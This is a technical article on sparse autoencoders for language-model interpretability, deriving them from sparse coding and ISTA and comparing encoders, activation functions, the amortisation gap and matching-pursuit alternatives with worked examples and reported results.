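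### ISTA and LISTA

The repeated step is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. *SC-VAE* (2023) writes it with the terms collected in a way that already resembles a network:

z ← h(Wₑx + Sz), with Wₑ = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L.

L is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, and 1/L is the step size. In the example the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, so η was 2/3. The function h moves every entry towards zero by λ/L, and sets an entry to zero if it would otherwise cross zero. For non-negative codes, h(v) is ReLU(v − λ/L).

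S is called the mutual inhibition matrix. If two atoms point in similar directions, an active latent for one lowers the other's coefficient, because it already explains part of what the other would explain. In the example, the atoms point away from one another, so an active latent raises the other coefficients instead. Every entry of S is 1/3, so the French coefficient of 1 adds 1/3 to all three latents at the second step. Adding this to Wₑx = (1, 0, −1) gives (1.33, 0.33, −0.67), and the ReLU sets the last entry to zero.

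Since the L1 problem is convex, ISTA reaches its global minimum, as *Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* (2020) notes, but it can be slow. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes the need to solve this inner problem repeatedly as a key bottleneck of dictionary learning. It describes the convergence as typically sublinear, meaning that the error does not keep falling by a constant factor as it did in the table. FISTA accelerates ISTA by adding a momentum term.

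In 2010 Gregor and LeCun proposed learning the iteration with a network called LISTA ("learned ISTA"), which has a fixed number of layers that each carry out one update. Wₑ, S and the thresholds are trained by backpropagation, instead of being computed from D, so that the output comes close to codes found by a slower solver. Gregor and LeCun reported that LISTA reached an approximate solution about 20 times faster than FISTA. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) treats LISTA as an early case of amortisation, which means training a model once to predict the solutions of many similar optimisation problems.

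*Learned Greedy Method (LGM)* also describes a version that needs no target codes. The dictionary D is learned along with the other parameters, and the whole network is trained to reconstruct its input, which makes it an autoencoder. With only one layer, the S term is zero because the code it acts on is zero. This leaves an encoder, z = h(Wₑx), and a decoder, Dz, which together form a sparse autoencoder.

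Computing codes in a single pass matters at the scale of language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens. But a shared encoder may return a worse code than optimisation would, as Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) state in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. The amortisation gap measures the difference between the two codes.

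### Untying the weights

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the usual sparse autoencoder in this way and make the remaining substitutions explicit. They give the decoder an offset b, so that the reconstruction is Dz + b. With a step size of 1, the first step then applies its nonlinearity to Dᵀx − Dᵀb. They replace D in the encoder by a separate matrix W of the same shape, and −Dᵀb by a free bias bₑ:

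z = g(Wᵀx + bₑ), x̂ = Dz + b,

where g is the nonlinearity. Their reason is that a single gradient step gives only a rough code, and free parameters can make it more accurate.

The example shows what the freedom is worth. Leave the numbers latent with its own atom as its encoder direction, and set the other two to

w1 = (1, 0.577) for French,
w2 = (0, 1.155) for legal language.

On x = (1.5, 0.866) the encoder now returns exactly (2, 1, 0) in one pass. The legal latent's encoder weights are at right angles to the French atom, so French no longer interferes with it. This encoder is exact for every text without numbers and for every text with numbers alone. But for a text with French at strength 2 and numbers at strength 1, it returns (1, 0, 0) instead of (2, 0, 1). The correct French coefficient is x1 + 0.577·x2 when legal language is also present and x1 − 0.577·x2 when numbers are. The French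 latent has only one set of weights, so it cannot compute both. Training will favour the mixtures that occur most often and affect the loss most.

In this encoder, the French latent reads along one direction (w1) and writes along another (d1). A latent's encoder weights therefore show what it detects, while its decoder column shows what it contributes to the reconstruction. With tied weights, the two directions were the same.

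Learning the weights separately may matter less in deep unrolled networks. *Algorithm Unrolling* (2019) cites theoretical work showing that the best weights of LISTA approach a fixed relation to one another as the number of layers grows, so learning them separately may bring no benefit in the limit. This result applies to networks with many layers, so it gives no reason to tie the weights of a single layer.

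Gao and colleagues initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so it starts out computing the gradient step. They do this to limit dead latents, which stop firing altogether and tend to accumulate in large autoencoders. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in their experiments. With this initialisation and an additional loss that gives dead latents something to reconstruct, only 7% were dead in the autoencoder with 16 million latents.

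The derivation explains the encoder's form, but that form alone is weak evidence of a link to sparse coding, because any ReLU layer can be written as one iteration of ISTA with non-negative codes for some hypothetical dictionary. *Deep Interpretable Non-Rigid Structure from Motion* (2019) describes how Papyan had earlier interpreted an ordinary network layer, ReLU(Wᵀx − b), in this way and extended the interpretation to whole stacks of layers. A sparse autoencoder's link to sparse coding comes from its training objective, which rewards sparse codes that reconstruct the activation through D.

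### Each activation function solves a small problem

So far the nonlinearity has been a ReLU because the codes had to be non-negative and the penalty was the L1 norm. Other constraints lead to other functions. Write u for the list of numbers that enters the nonlinearity. Zhu and colleagues use the proximal operator, which returns the code z that minimises

½‖z − u‖² + λR(z),

where R is the penalty. A constraint counts as a penalty that is zero for allowed codes and infinite for all others. With R equal to the sum of the coefficients and z ≥ 0, each entry can be treated separately, and the best choice is max(ui − λ, 0). This is soft thresholding, the same thing as a ReLU with a negative bias.

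An L0 penalty instead adds λ to the loss for every non-zero coefficient, whatever its size. Keeping an entry ui at its full value adds λ to the loss, and setting it to zero adds ½ui², so keeping it gives a lower loss only if ui is greater than √(2λ). The resulting function leaves large entries unchanged and sets small ones to zero. This is called hard thresholding in signal processing. The non-negative version is called JumpReLU in the autoencoder literature, because the output jumps from zero to the threshold θ instead of rising gradually.

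If the code may have at most k non-zero entries, all of them positive, the way to meet this constraint with the least computation is to keep only the k largest entries, as the k-sparse autoencoder does. The resulting function, TopK, also applies a ReLU, which sets any negative values among those k entries to zero. Gao and colleagues include this ReLU in their implementation but found that it made no visible difference to training, since the k largest entries are almost always positive.

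The functions act as follows on the same four numbers, with λ = 0.5 and k = 2:

| Penalty or constraint | Function | Result for u = (3, 1.2, 0.6, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | ReLU | (3, 1.2, 0.6, 0) |
| z ≥ 0, L1 penalty | ReLU with threshold 0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0) |
| z ≥ 0, L0 penalty | JumpReLU with θ = 1 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| z ≥ 0, at most k non-zero entries | TopK | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) |
| At most k non-zero entries, either sign | AbsTopK | (3, 0, 0, −2) |

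*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the same functions geometrically. ReLU is the orthogonal projection onto the set of non-negative vectors, which means it returns the point in that set closest to u. TopK is the projection onto the non-negative vectors with at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU is not a projection onto a single set. Its outputs are either zero or at least θ, and a projection onto those values would round an entry of 0.9θ up to θ, whereas JumpReLU sends it to zero. Hindupur and colleagues therefore write JumpReLU as the sum of a ReLU shifted by θ and θ times a step function, which is a projection of a shifted input onto the values 0 and 1.

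The match between JumpReLU and the L0 penalty is looser in a trained autoencoder than in the table, because the thresholds are learned parameters and need not equal √(2λ) for the λ in the loss. The thresholds are also awkward to learn, because a tiny change in one usually leaves the number of active latents the same, which makes the gradient of the L0 penalty zero. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an approximate gradient near the threshold.

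Zhu and colleagues also use their scheme to explain why JumpReLU and TopK outperformed ReLU in earlier experiments. They assign the plain ReLU an L1 penalty with a weight close to zero, and the other two an L0 penalty with a substantial weight. But the encoder has a free bias, and a ReLU with a bias of −λ is soft thresholding at λ. The size of the penalty assigned to ReLU therefore depends on whether the bias counts as part of the activation function. A more solid difference is that soft thresholding shrinks every entry that survives, while JumpReLU and TopK leave the surviving entries unchanged.

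### Dropping the sign constraint

AbsTopK, the last row of the table, is Zhu and colleagues' own proposal. They argue that many concepts have two opposite ends, such as male and female, and that non-negative codes split each such concept into two atoms. In their illustration, one AbsTopK latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

They trained JumpReLU, TopK and AbsTopK autoencoders on four language models. In one test, they used the autoencoders to steer two of these models towards safer answers and measured the result on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Every method raised the HarmBench score from under 20 to around 70 or 80. AbsTopK scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than the other two autoencoders on HarmBench and 0.7 to 2.8 points higher on MMLU. It also reconstructed activations more accurately at most levels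 of sparsity.

An AbsTopK autoencoder with m latents is equivalent to a TopK autoencoder with 2m latents that come in opposite pairs. The second latent in each pair is a copy of the first with all its weights and its encoder bias reversed in sign, so TopK selects the same entries and rebuilds the same activation. This partly explains the reconstruction result, because AbsTopK has a richer dictionary than TopK at equal m. The best TopK autoencoder with 2m latents can do at least as well as AbsTopK with m. Whether the pairing itself helps depends on the concepts. French, for example, has no opposite, and the plane example needed non-negativity to rule out the false code (1, 0, −1).

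### Why the L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients of concepts that are present as well as those that are absent. Suppose a concept has true coefficient a and its atom is orthogonal to all the others. The loss for an estimated coefficient z is ½(a − z)² + λz. At z = a the reconstruction error has a slope of zero, so reducing z slightly barely raises the error, while the penalty falls at the constant rate λ. The minimum is therefore at z = a − λ, or at zero if a is smaller than λ. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves the same result for the loss without the factor ½, where the coefficient is max(a − λ/2, 0).

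When atoms overlap, the shrinkage can be greater. For the text x = 2·d1 + d2, solving the L1 problem exactly gives

z = (2 − 2λ, 1 − 2λ, 0) for λ up to 0.5.

With λ = 0.1 the code is (1.8, 0.8, 0). Both nonzero coefficients shrink by 0.2, which is a tenth of the original French coefficient and a fifth of the legal one. At λ = 0.5 the legal coefficient falls to zero. The loss itself causes this shrinkage, so even a perfect solver would produce it, and untying the encoder doesn't remove it. The encoder could produce larger coefficients, but the L1 penalty trains it to keep them small.

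For a single activation the repair is easy. Once the solver has identified the French and legal atoms as the active ones, least squares on those two atoms alone restores (2, 1, 0). Orthogonal matching pursuit does this at every step. Sparse autoencoders need the repair built into the encoder or the loss:

- TopK needs no penalty in the loss, because the activation function itself limits the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues give the removal of shrinkage as one reason for choosing it. Another is that they can set k directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it.
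- JumpReLU autoencoders replace the L1 penalty by an L0 penalty, which charges the same amount for a coefficient of 2 as for one of 1.8.
- Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, decide in one part of the encoder which latents are active and estimate their strength in another. The L1 penalty applies only to the part that decides.
- SpaDE, a design by Hindupur and colleagues, requires the coefficients of every code to sum to 1, so the L1 norm is constant and cannot shrink.

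Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of active latents, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders and about as well as gated ones. The advantage over ReLU increased with the total number of latents. Shrinkage probably explains only part of this advantage, since TopK also changes which latents are active.

### A problem inside a problem

The two alternating steps of dictionary learning correspond to two nested problems, with the codes as the inner one and the dictionary as the outer one. Hindupur and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder keeps the outer problem and exchanges the inner one. In the notation used here, training solves

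minimise, over D, W and bₑ, the sum over all activations of ‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z),

where z is the point of the set S closest to Wᵀx + bₑ.

This is a bilevel optimisation problem because the code in the upper line must solve the problem in the lower line. S now stands for the set of allowed codes, not the matrix in ISTA. For a ReLU encoder, S is the set of non-negative vectors, and for TopK it is the set of non-negative k-sparse vectors. For other encoders, including JumpReLU, Hindupur and colleagues allow a more general function in place of the squared distance.

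The inner problem of sparse coding measures the distance between x and its reconstruction, in activation space. The encoder's inner problem measures the distance between two codes and doesn't involve D at all. If the atoms are orthonormal the two agree. In that case

‖x − Dz‖² = ‖Dᵀx − z‖² + a term that does not depend on z,

an identity on which the proof in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* rests. An encoder with W = D then solves the sparse coding problem exactly in one pass, given the right threshold or the same k.

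If the atoms overlap, the code closest to Dᵀx may not be the one that best reconstructs the activation. In the example, Dᵀx is (1.5, 0, −1.5). The closest non-negative code is (1.5, 0, 0), at a squared distance of 2.25, and it leaves a squared reconstruction error of 0.75. The true code (2, 1, 0) is further away, at a squared distance of 3.5, but reconstructs the activation exactly. Some overlap is unavoidable in an overcomplete dictionary, and Costa and colleagues note that theory guarantees recovery of the code in one step only if the dictionary's coherence is small enough.

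The set S and the linear map that precedes it also determine which regions of activation space can turn on a latent, and so which kinds of concept an encoder can isolate.

### The best autoencoder cannot beat the best sparse code

One consequence follows without any experiment. Let E(D, Z) be the total loss on a set of activations X, and suppose that both methods use the same loss, the same number of atoms and the same constraints on the codes. Sparse coding may choose any allowed Z. A sparse autoencoder may choose only codes of the form f(X), where f is a function its encoder can compute. Take the best possible autoencoder and write down its dictionary and its codes. This pair is also a candidate for sparse dictionary learning, which will keep it unless something better exists. Therefore

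min E(D, Z) over D and all allowed Z ≤ min E(D, f(X)) over D and all encoders f.

Hindupur and colleagues describe the encoder as restricting the search space, so an autoencoder need not reach the full sparse coding solution. The two sides are equal only if some optimal dictionary has optimal codes that the encoder can produce for every activation in the set. A more flexible encoder, such as one with several ISTA steps and freely learned weights, can produce more codes, so it can lower the right-hand side but not raise it.

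The inequality compares the best possible solutions of the two methods, but neither training procedure is certain to find its best solution. Zhu and colleagues describe the encoder as a way around the difficult joint optimisation over codes and dictionary. The encoder greatly reduces the computation needed for training, but the loss is still non-convex in the encoder and decoder weights. K-SVD may also get stuck at a suboptimal solution, so a particular autoencoder can end up with a lower loss than a particular run of classical dictionary learning.

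If both methods use the same fixed dictionary, the optimal code for each individual activation, including new ones, has a loss no higher than that of the encoder's code. But if each method has learned its own dictionary, either may do better on activations that neither was trained on.

A lower loss also does not necessarily mean a more useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1. It can reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its latents densely through the space, but we then learn nothing from its dictionary about the structure of the data.

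### The linear case

In a linear autoencoder, computing the code with an encoder instead of optimising it for each input does not raise the minimum reconstruction error. This network has no nonlinearity or sparsity penalty, takes data with the mean subtracted, and has fewer latents than the activation has dimensions. The code is z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is DWᵀx. The rank limit is the same as for PCA, so the network can do no better than project the data onto the PCA subspace. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that the squared error has no local minima other than this solution, and that all other stationary points are saddle points.

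If D is fixed and its atoms are linearly independent, the best code for an activation x is the least-squares solution (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀx. This code is linear in x, so a linear encoder can compute it exactly, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

However, the network finds only the subspace, since it can mix the atoms and undo the mixing in the codes. Requiring orthonormal atoms leaves some of this freedom. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that rotating the atoms within the subspace does not change the loss behind PCA. If the data have variances of 3, 2 and 1 along three perpendicular axes, and the network has two latents, PCA returns the first two axes in order. The linear autoencoder can return those axes or two directions at 45 degrees to each of them, and either pair gives an average squared error of 1.

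A sparsity penalty can distinguish between these two solutions. An activation of length 2 along the first PCA axis has the code (2, 0) in the PCA axes and (1.41, 1.41) in the rotated ones. Both codes give the same reconstruction, but the rotated code has two active latents instead of one, and its L1 norm is 2.83 instead of 2.

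## What does the one-pass encoder miss?

A linear encoder can recover the coefficients exactly when the atoms are linearly independent, but the atoms of an overcomplete dictionary can't be. The mixed text x = 2·d1 + d2 has inner products (1.5, 0, −1.5) with the three atoms, so the tied ReLU encoder misses the legal language, whose atom is d2. Raising the legal latent's bias would make it fire on this text, but also on a text with none of the three concepts, which has the same inner product of 0 with the legal atom.

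### A kink that no latent can follow

Untying the weights moves the error somewhere else. The untied encoder described earlier was exact for French mixed with legal language and wrong for French mixed with numbers, and no choice of weights gets both right. Assume that codes are non-negative and that at most two concepts are present. Legal language makes x2 positive and numbers make it negative, so the two formulas for the French coefficient, x1 + 0.577·x2 and x1 − 0.577·x2, combine into one (0.577 is 1/√3):

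z1 = x1 + |x2|/√3.

The absolute value gives the French coefficient a kink along the line x2 = 0, where the purely French texts lie. A ReLU latent computes max(0, w·x + b), and its only kink is where the output reaches zero. The French coefficient is well above zero on both sides of this line, so no ReLU latent can reproduce it. JumpReLU and TopK latents can't either, because an active latent still outputs a linear function of x.

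A more elaborate nonlinearity would not help either. The activations in which French has strength 2 form a V with its point at (2, 0). A latent that depends only on a single projection w·x gives the same output along any line perpendicular to w, so the activations where it outputs 2 are made up of parallel straight lines and cannot form a V.

Computing the exact code requires a comparison between atoms, because each entry is two thirds of the difference between that atom's inner product and the smallest of the three. For inner products (1.5, 0, −1.5), the differences are (3, 1.5, 0) and the code is (2, 1, 0). An encoder with one extra hidden layer can compute this, since |x2| = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2).

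The tied encoder is exact when only one concept is present, as the first example with these atoms showed, but errors begin when two are present.

### Why the gap is never zero

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, first posted in November 2024, prove that the same failure occurs in any number of dimensions. Their theorem concerns codes with m entries, of which at most k are non-zero, with k at least 2. A dictionary D maps these codes into d dimensions, where d is smaller than m but at least k·log(m/k). D must also have the restricted isometry property, which means that for some constant δ between 0 and 1,

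(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z. Such a dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes, so two different sparse codes can't land on the same activation, and a good enough solver can recover the code from x (up to signs). The theorem states that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a ReLU cannot recover all of these codes, whatever its weights. Its amortisation gap is therefore greater than zero.

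The proof is a dimension count. Suppose we have m activations, each containing a different single atom, and we write the encoder's values before the ReLU in a table with one row per activation and one column per latent. For the output to be correct, the diagonal must contain the true coefficients, and every other entry must be zero or negative. Since k is at least 2, the encoder must also handle the sum of any two of these activations. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so its values for the sum are the sum of the two rows. The latent for the first atom must still give the same coefficient, so the second atom must add zero to it. The same holds for every pair, so all entries off the diagonal are zero and the table has rank m. But the encoder computed the table from activations with only d numbers each, so its rank is at most d, which is a contradiction.

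For the tied encoder in the plane, the table has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The −0.5 entries are the interference that spoils the encoding of mixtures. The step with pairs requires only that an active latent outputs its value unchanged, so it also applies to JumpReLU and TopK. O'Neill and colleagues note that the result also holds for encoders with biases.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for noisy data in which each atom is either present or absent. If an atom overlaps with another without being parallel to it, no function of a single projection gives, for every x, the correct probability that the atom is present. The paper illustrates the reason with wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less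 likely, although the grass is as wet as before. Statisticians call this explaining away. The result covers most one-pass autoencoders but not TopK, because whether a TopK latent fires depends on the values of all the others.

Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) had already proved that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. Their proofs assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a suitable random distribution, and they conclude that recovery succeeds with high probability. This is compatible with the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, which requires exact recovery of every k-sparse code. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few randomly chosen atoms usually interfere with one another only slightly, so an encoder can find the right atoms for most activations and still get their coefficients a little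 wrong. The theorem rules out a gap of zero but doesn't give its size, which has to be measured.

### Sixteen atoms in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data, where the true codes and atoms are known. Their data had 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with 3 atoms active in each sample. They compared four ways of computing codes:

- a standard sparse autoencoder;
- the same decoder with an MLP as its encoder, which has at least one additional hidden layer;
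- sparse coding, with gradient steps on each code under an L1 penalty;
- inference-time optimisation, which keeps the dictionary of a trained sparse autoencoder, discards its encoder and optimises the code for each input.

A method's score is the average absolute correlation between each latent and the true source paired with it, so a perfect score is 1.

In one test, where the encoders trained directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the sparse autoencoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 20 active atoms. When the methods had the true dictionary but not the codes, the MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder, and inference-time optimisation scored highest.

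The ranking changed when the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes. Inference-time optimisation lost its advantage and only matched the standard autoencoder, while the MLPs were only slightly better at predicting codes. Sparse coding scored more than 10% above all of them. For the atoms, both sparse coding and the MLPs beat the standard autoencoder by about 10%. The likely explanation is that errors in the codes had already damaged the dictionary during training, because every update to the atoms depends on the current codes, and a better solver applied afterwards has to work with those damaged atoms.

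Vafaii and colleagues report that Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found the same in controlled experiments, where replacing the encoder with an iterative solver on the same learned dictionary did not close the gap in recovering the true features.

The joint test used only 1,024 training samples, so its ranking may not hold for autoencoders trained on billions of tokens. Sparse coding also beat the autoencoder in nearly all of a range of other small settings, and by more where theory predicts that the codes are recoverable. When O'Neill and colleagues made some atoms much more common than others, as concepts in language are, scores in the joint test fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding still came first, but with a smaller lead.

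### Interpretability scores on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three of these designs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 9, using 406 million tokens. The activations have 768 dimensions, and each dictionary had 16,896 atoms. For sparse coding they used the locally competitive algorithm, an iterative method in which active atoms inhibit overlapping ones, running 100 steps per batch.

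They scored 500 random latents from each model. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the ten tokens that activated the latent most strongly and the output words the latent promotes, and asked for an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4o used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The latent's score was the F1 of these predictions, which combines precision and recall.

| Encoder | Normalised error | Active latents per token | Dead latents | Median F1 |
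|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 (ignoring tiny values) | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP's score is evidence against the worry that a more powerful encoder will learn latents people can't understand, but it is weaker evidence that better codes are easier to interpret. Sparse coding produced the best codes on artificial data but scored no higher than the one-pass encoder in this test. O'Neill and colleagues suspect the cause is their own implementation, which they had not optimised for this scale, and they leave open why the MLP scored so well. The three models also differ in how many latents they use per token. Because the explanations rely on the strongest activations, a latent could score well and still respond to unrelated things when it activates more weakly.

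### Matching pursuit

O'Neill and colleagues optimised codes with gradient steps. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, instead adds atoms one at a time. It starts with the whole activation as the residual. At each step, it selects the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom, scaled by that inner product, from the residual.

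On the mixed text, the first two steps are:

| Step | Inner products with the residual | Atom selected | Code afterwards | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | French | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0, 0.75, −0.75) | Legal | (1.5, 0.75, 0) | 0.19 |

The first step produces the same code as the tied encoder. Subtracting 1.5·d1 leaves the residual (0, 0.866), which has no French component, and the legal atom now has the largest inner product with it. After two steps the algorithm has found the right atoms, but both coefficients are a quarter too small. Further steps would alternate between the same two atoms, each reducing the squared error to a quarter of its previous value. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all selected coefficients after each choice, reaches (2, 1, 0) at the second step.

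Costa and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder, MP-SAE, whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. The encoder and decoder share one dictionary, so MP-SAE has about half the parameters of an untied autoencoder. After each step the residual is orthogonal to the atom just selected, and its length never increases, so extra steps can't make the reconstruction worse.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, MP-SAE with 1,000 atoms reconstructed images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at every level of sparsity. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a whole batch instead of for each input. With 10 active atoms per image, MP-SAE's reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other autoencoders levelled off.

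The dictionaries also looked different. The atoms that MP-SAE used most often resembled short pen strokes, but those with the largest average coefficients resembled whole digits. MP-SAE tended to select the digits in its early steps and then correct them with strokes. ReLU learned mostly whole digits, and the other three learned mostly strokes. Atoms in the MP-SAE dictionary overlapped more than those in the other dictionaries, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. Costa and colleagues conclude that one-pass encoders push training towards nearly orthogonal atoms, because these are the only atoms they can handle well. The encoder therefore implicitly constrains the dictionary, in addition to the constraints written into the loss. MNIST can show this tendency clearly, but it has no known true atoms, and the data were images, not a network's activations.

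Matching pursuit also works without a trained dictionary. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) uses stored activations as atoms, starting with the most frequent ones and adding those that the current dictionary reconstructs worst. With a million tokens, the method matched sparse autoencoders trained on hundreds of millions, which made it practical for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

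### The gap in larger language models

The cleanest way to measure the gap is to freeze a dictionary and change only the method that computes the codes. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, did this on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, replacing trained TopK encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit using 64 active atoms. He measured the share of the model's ability to predict text that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well as before, and 0 means no better than with the activation set to zero.

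His own design restricts each atom to a few non-zero entries, which saves storage. For comparison he trained ordinary dense dictionaries with the same number of learned decoder values. At layer 12 the results were:

| Dictionary | Qwen: encoder | Qwen: pursuit | Llama: encoder | Llama: pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 atoms, 7 entries each | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| 16,384 atoms, 30 entries each | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
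| 16,384 atoms, 102 entries each | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| 240 dense atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| 816 dense atoms | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The gap is as large as 0.118 for the sparsest atoms and no more than 0.007 for the dense ones. The table does not include the usual sparse autoencoder, which has an overcomplete dictionary, dense atoms and an untied encoder, so 0.007 is not an estimate of its gap. The activations have 2,048 dimensions, so the dictionaries with 240 or 816 atoms are not overcomplete, and their atoms need not overlap. The dictionaries with 16,384 atoms are overcomplete, but their unusual atoms and tied encoders may widen the gap.

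An encoder can distort a comparison between dictionaries. With their own encoders, the 240 dense atoms beat the 30-entry atoms by 0.060 on Llama and 0.012 on Qwen. When matching pursuit replaces both encoders, the lead on Llama shrinks to 0.007, and on Qwen the 30-entry atoms are ahead by 0.005.

The improvement takes much more computing time. On one graphics processor, the encoder handled about 1.8 million tokens per second, while orthogonal matching pursuit handled about 13,000. Mendoza-Smith therefore recommends the encoder for routine use and orthogonal matching pursuit for offline analysis.

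### Do better codes give better interpretations?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that an interpretation is only as good as the code it rests on, because a wrong code attributes the activation to the wrong concepts even if the reconstruction is accurate. The one-pass encoder makes this kind of error when it encodes the mixed text as purely French. They expect the gap to be largest when concepts are correlated or form a hierarchy, which is common in real networks.

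The evidence from language models is less clear. Chanin (2025) trained matching pursuit autoencoders with 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. Vafaii and colleagues judge that iterative inference has given mixed results on language models, citing this work and a later paper. A stronger solver can lower the reconstruction error by combining atoms in ways that match no concept.

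Vafaii and colleagues obtained better results on the same layer with their method, BeFOND, which has no encoder. Each latent has a probability of being active, and repeated updates adjust all the probabilities together. This lets an active latent suppress others with overlapping atoms. BeFOND also rescales the dictionary updates to compensate for rare atoms receiving less training.

BeFOND scored higher than one-pass autoencoders on two tests. In the probing test, a classifier has to recognise a concept from a single latent, and the score is its average accuracy over 113 tasks. RAVEL measures whether an intervention on latents can change one attribute in the model's output without changing the others. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.789 on probing, and the best one-pass autoencoder trained on the same 50 million tokens scored 0.774. On RAVEL the scores were 0.827 and 0.748. BeFOND also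 did better than public autoencoders trained on 8 billion tokens, which scored about 0.774 on probing and 0.756 on RAVEL. The advantage on probing is small, and it shrank when the classifier could use five latents.

It's unclear how much of this advantage comes from the codes. Vafaii and colleagues also tested another iterative method, which trained its dictionary with a standard optimiser. It scored 0.751 on probing and 0.685 on RAVEL, below the one-pass autoencoders. Iteration alone was therefore not enough, and BeFOND's way of learning the dictionary may matter as much as its way of computing codes. In experiments on artificial data, they removed only the interactions between latents from BeFOND's inference, and it recovered the true atoms less well, especially where the atoms overlapped strongly.

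### What the next layer can read

A more powerful encoder can find better codes, but it might also extract features that the network itself does not use. The network's next layer takes weighted sums of the activation and applies a simple nonlinearity, much as a one-pass encoder does. If only repeated subtraction can reveal a coefficient, no single neuron in that layer can compute it, so the network may not use it. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this concern to Bricken and colleagues, who therefore used simple encoders to study a transformer in 2023.

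*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the objection more exact by splitting the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first is that activations are sums of concept directions. The second, linear accessibility, is that a linear readout can recover each concept. Sparse coding needs only the first. The paper proves that also requiring linear accessibility reduces the number of concepts a layer can hold, but that this number can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A network could therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions and still read each one with a single projection. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders as one about linearly accessible, approximately orthogonal directions.

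*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) adds a reason why training might favour such a representation. A small error in an activation changes an inner product only slightly. A more compact scheme could store the positions and values of the non-zero coefficients, but one corrupted position would ruin the result, and the scheme would be hard to learn by gradient descent. This is a good argument for expecting activations of the form Dz, but it is less useful for deciding how to compute z, since matching pursuit assumes the same linear form.

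O'Neill and colleagues reply that the restriction to simple encoders is too strict, because many rounds of attention and MLP computation produced the activation. The later layers matter more for the objection, and they can also do more than a single neuron. In the plane example, computing x1 + |x2|/√3 takes only one hidden layer, which a transformer's MLP block has. The block could then write the result to the residual stream for later layers to use. The objection is therefore weak against an MLP encoder and stronger against a solver that needs 100 steps.

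A one-pass encoder is also not a good model of the next layer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* points out that a layer amounts to only one linear probe per neuron, and suggests that each layer does more than extract individual concepts. A sparse autoencoder with millions of latents has far more probes than the layer it is supposed to imitate. Its encoder is also trained for reconstruction, which does not tie its weights to those of the next layer.

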